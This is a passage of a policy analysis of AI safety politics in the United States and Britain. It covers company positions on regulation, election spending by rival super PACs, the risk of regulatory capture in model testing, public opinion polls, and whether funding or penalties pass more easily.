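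| OpenAI | CAISI would become the central testing body | Wants standards for when to slow or stop, but hasn't said whether CAISI could enforce them | Yes |
| Google | National security agencies would get early access to some models | No, developers would certify their own compliance | Yes, at first only to check that a company followed its own plan |
| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator would license models | Yes, by refusing a licence | As part of licensing |
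| Meta | The government would get partly trained models and company staff during training | No | Not mentioned |

All five are willing to help governments examine their models, as the simple theory predicts. A public testing centre costs a developer little, and a good result reassures customers. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic also help pay for Britain's Alignment Project. OpenAI's research vice-president, Mia Glaese, said the field needed independent teams testing different approaches, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

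The theory explains Anthropic's position less well. In July 2026, the company called for civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic builds some of the most capable models, so it could lose months of sales if a government used this power. It also had commercial reasons for the proposal, because governments could block its rivals' models too.

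The draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress was weaker than the company's public position suggested. After the draft leaked, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, explained that under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model and support its request with an independent evaluator's assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a draft bill needn't contain everything a company wants, but thought this one showed that Anthropic would settle for too little. Cimino said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas were too new to put into law.

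### Federal override of state laws

The industry's most consistent request has been for a federal law that overrides state laws, which is called preemption. It would spare developers from following up to 50 sets of rules. It could also remove strict state laws and put little in their place, so companies' views depend on what they expect Congress to pass.

Anthropic says it would accept federal preemption of state AI laws only with a strong federal standard, and Cimino promised to revise the leaked draft to make clearer what states could still do. Google thinks the federal government should lead on national security, but hasn't taken an explicit position on preemption. OpenAI asked for preemption in 2025 and now treats state laws as a step toward a national standard.

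Under a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, companies would face a federal version of the toughest state laws and a stronger CAISI, and in return Congress would override many state laws on AI development. Lehane called many of the draft's provisions worthy of support. Some of the fiercest opposition came from safety campaigners. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the tax credit proposal, ran advertisements against Trahan.

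By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three tougher bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models and that none would override stronger state laws. Of the five companies in the table, only Anthropic and Microsoft had clearly asked for the government to have that power. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had both repeated their calls for stricter rules on 30 November (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). These bills will be a better test of those calls than SB 53 was, because they would cost the companies much more.

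### Investors, chipmakers, open models and start-ups

The largest laboratories don't represent the whole industry. A venture capital firm may own shares in dozens of start-ups, so it loses if rules make it harder for new companies to compete. The firm Andreessen Horowitz has funded much of the campaign against state regulation. At one of its events in October 2026, investors and founders praised the government's hands-off approach and its spending on military AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Olson would have expected investors and founders to support both policies.

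Chipmakers care more about export controls. Nvidia signed the White House's voluntary safety accord, which affects it little because most of its business is selling chips rather than releasing the most advanced models. Controls on exports to China reduce its sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was considering tighter controls in its annual defence bill. Anthropic supports tighter controls, which would mainly restrict chipmakers and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

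Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, have a technical reason to worry about regulation. They can't recall a model once other people have copied it, whereas a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. A rule that requires developers to monitor a model or shut it down could therefore amount to a ban on open models. OpenAI and Google, which earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, have signed statements in support of open ones. Lehane wants safety rules to cover only the few laboratories with the most capable systems.

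Critics see self-interest here too. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, argues that OpenAI is building a "regulatory moat" that will protect established companies. But small competitors would be exempt, which weakens the argument. It is stronger for start-ups close to the frontier, which would lose the exemption just as they became serious rivals.

### Election spending

Two political networks fought over AI rules in the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on federal elections. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from OpenAI investors. Public First started a few months later to oppose it, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The spending and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million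 Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Leading donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other supporters of AI safety |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Winners among the congressional candidates it backed | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
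| New York primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future had a success rate of 85%, compared with 59% for Public First, mostly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general election races, perhaps because the industry had become so unpopular. Leading the Future also lost some expensive races. Two linked committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

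The larger totals in news reports count different things. Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments, but its main committee had received only about $76 million by 14 October, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. That committee paid out $52 million, including $47 million to other committees, which could spend it again. AI companies, executives and investors together gave over $180 million to political groups on both sides, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* puts Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's donations at $116 million and the Brockmans' at $50 million, but those figures cover all their political giving.

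The New York race shows why a company's official position isn't enough to judge what its leaders support. Bores wrote the RAISE Act, which OpenAI says it supported, yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, the network that spent $8 million against him. OpenAI says it is independent of the network, although *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that its policy chief was involved in planning it. After Bores lost, many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million. Leicht notes that the winner had been the favourite from the start, so the money may not have decided the race.

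Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, the nonprofit group behind the network. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from spending the first $20 million on election advertisements, which most reporters had assumed it would fund. The gift could still support election work indirectly. Under the usual reading of US tax rules, such a group has to keep election work below half of its spending, so each dollar it spends on public education lets it spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

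Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee that they will do what the donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Public First backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who later became a sponsor of the strictest of the three federal bills. She had already introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks, so she may have shared Public First's views before it backed her.

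The spending is closer to interest-group politics than to what Wilson described as entrepreneurial politics, in which an industry fights campaigners who have much less money. One of the companies that would have to follow the rules is partly funding the campaign for them, and Public First spent more than its opponents. Leicht expects much more money for AI safety to enter politics, because many employees of the leading laboratories care deeply about AI safety and will become rich when their companies go public. But Leicht warns that this money could lead opponents to spend more.

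### When companies fund or staff their own testers

Regulatory capture happens when an agency starts to serve the industry it oversees. A testing body is at risk if it depends on companies for money, staff or access to models.

Gifts are a riskier source of money than compulsory fees, because a company can stop giving after a bad result. The companies' payments to the Alignment Project are gifts, though they fund outside research rather than AISI's tests. The project's expert advisory board includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter. Kolter joined the board of directors of OpenAI, which helps fund the project, in 2024. This overlap is a good reason to have a published rule on when advisers must stay out of a decision, though it doesn't show that OpenAI influences the grants.

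Google's proposal goes much further. Google wants a private regulator, paid for by the industry, to write and enforce safety standards. A federal agency would supervise the regulator and have a final veto. Independent directors and company representatives would share the board. Google compares this to existing bodies such as the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. When Congress created that body in 2002, it allowed at most two of the five board members to be certified accountants, but Google doesn't propose a limit on company representatives.

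The proposed audits would also protect companies from embarrassment. Auditors would work from a fixed set of documents, and companies could fix problems before the auditors finished their report, which the public would never see. Some confidentiality makes sense, because publishing security flaws would help attackers. Until the regulator agreed on standards, the auditors would check only whether a company had followed its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* adds that Google is helping to decide which harms deserve a special regulator and which to leave to existing law.

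Staff can also create a conflict of interest. AISI has recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Meta offers to lend the government its own engineers. A tester who hopes to work for a laboratory has a reason not to annoy it. But a government that hired nobody with industry experience would struggle to test the models. Google argues that a regulator funded by the industry could pay market salaries. That would make experts easier to recruit and give them less reason to leave for a laboratory.

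The institutes' dependence on companies for access is the hardest to avoid. The institutes tell critics that they can't do their job without the companies' cooperation. Outsiders can test only the finished product, after its release. Testers need access from the developer to find out what a model could do without its safeguards, or to warn of a danger before the public is exposed to it. They also need the developer's engineers to explain how the system works. A developer might refuse access to its next model if an institute published harsh results about the last one, so even honest testers have a reason to be tactful.

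A law could remove that threat by requiring companies to give even critical testers access. The strictest of the three federal bills would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. But evaluators who worked beside the same engineers every day might come to share their views.

Other safeguards deal with who chooses the auditor. The White House accord has each company hire its own auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor that is too strict could lose the client. Anthropic's proposal to assign auditors at random would prevent companies from picking a lenient auditor or replacing a strict one. OpenAI endorsed AB 1405, a bill passed by California's legislature in 2026 that would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence.

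## What does the public support?

Large majorities of Americans support rules on AI, including some that most of the industry opposes. In a June 2024 poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over building the most powerful systems quickly, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, ran that poll, but independent pollsters have since found similarly large majorities. Those pollsters have rarely asked whether people would pay for safety research. Most voters still care more about other issues.

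### Rules on AI in general

In a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition, Gallup asked American adults to choose between AI safety rules and faster development. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% wanted to keep the rules even if AI developed more slowly. The interviews took place between 25 April and 5 May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026).

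Other pollsters offered different choices. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports on a choice between protecting the public and promoting innovation, while MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) covers a Harvard poll about a possible new regulator. Two other polls come from groups with political aims. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from a progressive organisation, and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is a newer poll by the group behind the 2024 figure.

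| Poll | Date and sample | Choice or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | April to May 2025, US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, or develop AI as quickly as possible | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News | May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Put protecting the public first, or promoting innovation | 80% to 19% |
| AI Policy Institute (campaign group) | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
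| MediaPost (Harvard CAPS/Harris) | Published October 2026, US voters | A bipartisan government agency should regulate AI | 74% in favour |
| Navigator Research (progressive group) | Published October 2026, national survey | More regulation of AI, or less | 66% to 12% |

Most of these questions make regulation easy to choose, because hardly anyone is against protecting the public. Gallup's question also combined AI safety with data security. 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would make their personal information less secure, so some of Gallup's 80% may have been thinking about privacy. Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted. Navigator's plainer question produced the lowest support, probably because people who were happy with the current rules didn't have to pick a side.

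One poll did describe a demanding rule, close to the licensing that Google and Meta reject. In February 2025, 73% of Americans supported mandatory safety measures and approval by a government board before release, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. However, the AI Policy Institute ran this poll too, and the other option was to leave all responsibility with users, which 7% chose.

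Support for AI regulation extends beyond the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,029 in Britain and 2,010 in Germany. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from one to seven. Average support was well above the midpoint in every country. It was highest in China, Britain and the United States, a little lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest in India and South Africa.

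### Slowing AI down

About two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 63% thought it was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% in a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago.

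Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to limit what companies build. A person worried about their job, for example, might want retraining instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults in September, found that people generally wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which would be hard to do while slowing down.

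In polling by the AI Policy Institute, support for a ban depended on the alternative offered. Voters preferred safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but they preferred a temporary ban to no rules at all by 63% to 17%. The first result is a better guide to what people want, because governments can nearly always choose something between a ban and no rules.

### Public money for safety research

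Few polls ask about spending. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 46.5% of 2,519 Americans surveyed in 2025 supported federal funding for AI research. The question covered AI research in general, so it is a poor measure of support for funding safety work. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might oppose that funding but support paying for research on how to control AI.

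Questions about science budgets are even less relevant. Albany CEO's *National Survey Shows Americans Want Congress to Invest More in Science* (2026) reports a January poll of 1,007 adults for Research!America, a group that campaigns for research funding. Respondents wanted Congress to invest more in science and technology, but 49% saw AI more as a risk than as an improvement to their lives. Neither result shows whether they would support a grant to an AI laboratory.

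None of these polls compared safety funding with regulation directly, so they can't show which one voters prefer. The difference between 46.5% support for research funding and 80% for safety rules isn't good evidence that rules are more popular, because the two questions have almost nothing in common. Pollsters could run a fair test cheaply by describing one safety problem and one cost to all respondents, such as $1 billion a year for testing advanced models. They would tell half the sample that taxpayers would pay and the other half that the law would make developers pay.

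### Who should carry the policy out?

Americans want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it will do it well. Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May poll of 2,064 adults in which two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use.

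People trust independent experts more than the government or AI companies. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves (people could choose more than one). Navigator Research also found that experts outside government and industry were the most trusted to regulate AI.

Distrust of government doesn't seem to turn people against regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for AI rules across the seven countries they studied. Distrust may still affect which rules people like. An outside audit or a research grant chosen by a panel of scientists might be easier to defend than a decision by a federal official, but pollsters would have to ask about each one to find out.

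### When the question names a cost

*AI Governance*, by the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, warns that ordinary polls find "areas of easy agreement". So in early 2026 Fathom asked 2,036 Americans to rate 20 principles, then reconsider them with a drawback attached, such as a higher cost to taxpayers. Support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it meant giving up some American control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards remained popular despite the drawbacks.

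Competition with China reduces support for regulation less than opponents suggest. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, a polling firm. A majority wanted stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Both sides in Congress can cite the Gallup poll, in which 79% thought it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but 80% still chose safety rules over speed.

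Lundgren and Tallberg ran a proper experiment. They showed people pairs of invented policies, each with three features that varied:

- whether the aim was safety or innovation
- whether governments or technology companies would be in charge
- whether the rules would be national or international

Comparing many such choices gives a separate estimate of each feature's effect. Making safety the aim raised a policy's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, from roughly 44% to 56%. The other two features had about a quarter of that effect. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small in China to rule out chance.

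The experiment's twelve-point difference is much smaller than the gap between 80% and 9% in Gallup's poll, partly because people in the experiment had other features to consider, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing. The policies also dealt with AI in workplaces, policing and war, and none had a stated cost. The experiment is good evidence that people in several countries care more about safety than innovation, but it can't show how much they would pay for safety.

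People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg measured that belief but didn't try to change it, so a campaign that frightened people might not strengthen that preference. Evidence on party cues, meaning the influence of knowing which party backs a policy, is weaker still. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, an advocacy think tank, found that voters agreed more with statements on AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. But the statements differed as well as the speakers. A cleaner test would attribute the same statement to a different politician for each half of the sample.

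### Are the parties moving apart?

The AI Policy Institute found no difference between the parties in 2024. Most later polls have found a difference, but its size depends on the question asked.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers careful development to speed (June 2024, campaign group) | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| Would keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (spring 2025) | 88% | 79% | 9 points |
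| Puts protecting the public before innovation (May 2026) | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| Thinks AI is developing too quickly (September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Wants more regulation (October 2026, progressive group) | 74% | 61% | 13 points |

These are different questions, so the table doesn't prove that the parties are moving apart. Pew's evidence is better because it asked the same question twice. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The change probably reflects Donald Trump's return to the White House as much as it reflects views of AI. Democrats and Republicans also felt much the same about AI companies in 2024, but Democrats had become far more hostile by May 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026).

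Majorities in both parties still want more regulation, and neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. In a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults in February and March whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled various issues better. On AI regulation, 22% of each party's supporters thought she would have done about the same as Trump, a much higher level of agreement than on other issues. A bill could therefore still attract votes from both parties, though a strong endorsement from either party's leader might change that.

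### Why a majority may not produce a law

Politicians risk little by opposing a policy if its supporters choose candidates for other reasons. Suppose that in a district of 100,000 voters, 70,000 want a law requiring AI companies to have a licence and 20,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a politician would lose 1,000 votes by supporting the law but only 700 by opposing it, even though most of the district wants it.

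Those percentages depend on salience, which is how important an issue is to people compared with others, and intensity, which is how strongly they feel about it. AI's salience is still low. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, Gallup, 2026) found that voters' main priorities before the 2026 midterms were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. In an April survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

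People feel more strongly about AI when it affects them where they live. Gallup's Jeffrey Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre nearby, including 48% who strongly opposed it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from its exit polls that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in November. Most Republicans didn't want one in their area either, but they still mostly voted for Republican candidates. A strong opinion may not change someone's vote if their party loyalty is stronger.

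Opposition to data centres can slow capability development, because large models are trained in them, but it isn't necessarily support for safety policy. It can also depend on the options a poll offers. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, support for banning data centres fell from 57% to 38% when people could choose safeguards instead.

The people most concerned about AI may have the least influence. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, university-level education and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than everyone else. Young Americans have grown especially negative about AI. In a survey by Gallup (2026) and Bentley University, 47% of those aged 18 to 29 thought it did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. But in the Fox News poll, 69% of voters under 30 called regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those over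 65.

In March 2025, Philip Fox cited the 75% result from the year before, but thought people didn't care enough about AI safety to put it on the political agenda. He saw this as an argument for public funding, because politicians would gain little from costly rules, whereas alignment research was cheap, hard to politicise and didn't need much public support. His premise that people don't care enough is weaker now. In the Fox News poll, 77% of voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, and Navigator Research found that support for more regulation had risen by six points in less than a year. Funding that needs little public support is also easy to cut, because few voters would notice.

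## Are subsidies easier to pass than penalties?

Supporters of public funding often argue that politicians will pay for AI safety long before they punish companies for neglecting it. Events since 2023 only partly support this. Britain funded safety work first and has put off legislation. In the United States, however, several states have passed rules while Congress has yet to vote on a small increase in federal safety funding, and the toughest restriction of 2026 needed no new law.

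### The argument that funding is easier

Fox thought strict AI rules had too little public support to pass openly and were too politically damaging to pass quietly. He thought funding alignment research could avoid both problems, and that neither party would have much reason to object if governments presented it as protection against cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and loss of control.

Arbel made a similar case in April 2026, but focused more on what politicians have to defend in public. A senator who backs a safety rule has to argue for restricting American companies while they compete with China, but one who backs a tax credit can describe it as an investment in American leadership. Credits and government contracts don't impose compliance costs or slow anyone down, so the industry has less to attack. Arbel thinks the case for them gets stronger as the race with China intensifies. Axios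 made the same point about the proposed 25% safety credit in March 2025, when it saw virtually no appetite among Republicans for new AI rules.

These arguments explain why few people would oppose a subsidy, but not why anyone would work hard to pass one. Wilson's client politics depends on a small group that benefits enough to lobby for the policy, and a safety subsidy may not have such a group. The credit would matter little to the largest developers, and a government testing centre has no shareholders to lobby for it.

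### Fox's Global Alignment Fund

Fox left open how governments would spend the roughly $3.6 billion a year that his proposed fund could raise. They could pool the money in one international laboratory, like the particle physics centre CERN, or each spend their own share. They could also pay researchers directly or give companies tax credits.

Countries without a leading AI company might wonder what they would get for their money. Fox suggested offering them access to advanced models. He also hoped the fund would set a precedent for cooperation between the United States and China. He didn't assume that anyone could solve alignment, but thought that if a large, well-funded effort failed, governments would at least learn that they needed another plan.

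The fund would find it hard to offer access, because it wouldn't control the models. In early June 2026, Anthropic offered the European Union access to its Mythos model after weeks of negotiation. Days later, the US government barred foreigners from using it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A country that had paid into Fox's fund in exchange for access could have lost that access in the same way.

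Britain's Alignment Project is the closest thing to the fund so far, but it has raised only about 1% of the yearly amount Fox wanted, and some of that came from companies and charities. It has been possible to raise small sums for alignment research, but Fox's larger claim remains untested.

### Funding in Congress

The clearest American test is the bill to give CAISI, the federal testing centre, a basis in law. The first version was part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Later that month, the House science committee considered the CAISI part as a separate bill, H.R. 9363, which offered $20 million a year for six years, reducing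 the total from $300 million to $120 million.

The committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called his own funding figure "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million. The committee's Republican chairman also supported more money but didn't want to endanger the bill, and the senior Democrat said she would have voted for the increase, as FedScoop reported. Obernolte then withdrew his amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how many technical experts the center could hire.

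Even if the bill becomes law, it won't provide any money by itself. Congress first authorises a programme, setting out what it may do and how much it may receive, and then appropriates the money in a separate spending bill. Congress could authorise $20 million but keep appropriating $10 million, as it has for the past three years.

The bill also has to reach a vote. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the AI bills that had cleared the science committee had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December. A related plan to give academics shared computing power had been waiting since March 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The committee approved it 29 to 0 in June 2026. Even a bill with no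 opponents can wait more than a year because nobody who controls the timetable needs it to pass.

The tax credit did worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Republicans to include it in their 2025 budget package. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome delaying tactics, but a budget package can pass with a simple majority if its provisions change spending or revenue. That rule allows a tax credit but usually excludes a requirement to test models. The package became law in July 2025 without the safety credit. It did let companies immediately deduct the cost of all domestic research, which makes both capability and safety research cheaper.

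This procedure favours measures that affect the budget, whether they are taxes or subsidies. A determined majority could therefore use it to pass a tax on unsafe conduct. The industry also could not count on favourable treatment in the 2025 package. An early version would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to one.

### Britain paid first

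Britain fits Fox's argument much better. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that the government announced £100 million in early 2023 for a taskforce on advanced models, which later became the AI Security Institute. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models but repeatedly delayed them. Britain still had no such law in December 2026, although the institute's funding had grown.

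The government had a large majority and could have passed a bill, so Parliament didn't cause the difference. Ministers could also fund the institute through an existing department's budget, without a separate law. Foreign policy probably mattered too, because most of the companies a British law would restrain are American. Kraus describes how the Trump administration threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American firms. Funding the institute doesn't restrict those firms, so it gives the US no reason to retaliate.

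### Rules in the states

California's veto of SB 1047 is weaker evidence that penalties are hard to pass than it first appears, because California and other states have since enacted AI laws. The legislature approved SB 1047 by large margins in 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new requirements.

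The penalties shrank before they became law. California's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A first violation that caused serious harm could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the training computing, so the maximum would have been at least $10 million. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's legislature passed fines of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for repeat violations, but Governor Hochul secured changes that cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

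H.R. 9363 shrank similarly, from $100 million a year to $20 million. Lawmakers seem able to pass small subsidies through a committee and small penalties through a state legislature, but they struggle with large versions of either.

SB 53 combines rules for AI developers with plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly to support safe AI research. The rules took effect with the law, but the legislature made CalCompute depend on a later budget vote. Companies have to pay for their own compliance, so a state can require it without finding any money, while a subsidy has to compete with schools and hospitals for state funds.

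California also counts against the idea that legislators won't restrain companies at home, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there.

### Rules in Europe

France's experience supports that idea. It proposed extending the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Kraus recounts that the French start-up Mistral then raised €105 million, and that one of its co-founders, a former French digital minister, warned that the Act could kill the company. In late 2023, about 18 months after its proposal, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models.

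The Act covered general-purpose models anyway when it became law in 2024, three years after the first draft. Developers of these models have had duties under it since August 2025. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. AI built into products such as medical devices would have until August 2028. The Commission had already withdrawn a separate directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Europe therefore passed a demanding law before the industry was fully organised against it, and has since found it harder to carry out or add to.

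### The federal bills

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law of comparable scope. The three leading proposals all involve a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ in what that regulator could require, as Hashim and colleagues explain.

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would set safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.
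- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to check developers, without binding federal safety standards.

The FRONTIER Act began with support from both parties. Obernolte introduced it in July with a fellow Republican, Scott Franklin, and Trahan was one of the original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan later rewrote it so that it would override only weaker state laws, and added audits and disclosure when AI helps build new models. Obernolte had not signed on to this stronger version by 1 December, Lau and colleagues report. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

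Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that lawmakers also haven't agreed on what the bill should contain. Trump seems much less likely to veto CAISI's budget than a licensing law, because his science adviser has already said that CAISI needs more resources.

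### Restricting models without a new law

The strongest American action against a frontier model in 2026 didn't go through Congress. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government review. Developers could give officials access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. In May, the White House had scrapped an earlier draft that proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Section 3(c) of the final order ruled out using that part of the order to create a mandatory licence (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

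Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar anyone who wasn't a US national, including foreign employees of American companies, from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). On 26 June, the government let a small group of American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

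On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, without waiting for a directive of its own, and it got approval for a wider launch in July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with very different politics, reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

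Arbel expected competition with China to weaken the case for restrictions. In this case, fear of what foreigners might do with a model led to a restriction. Politicians who would never restrict an American company for safety reasons may do so to keep its technology from foreign rivals.

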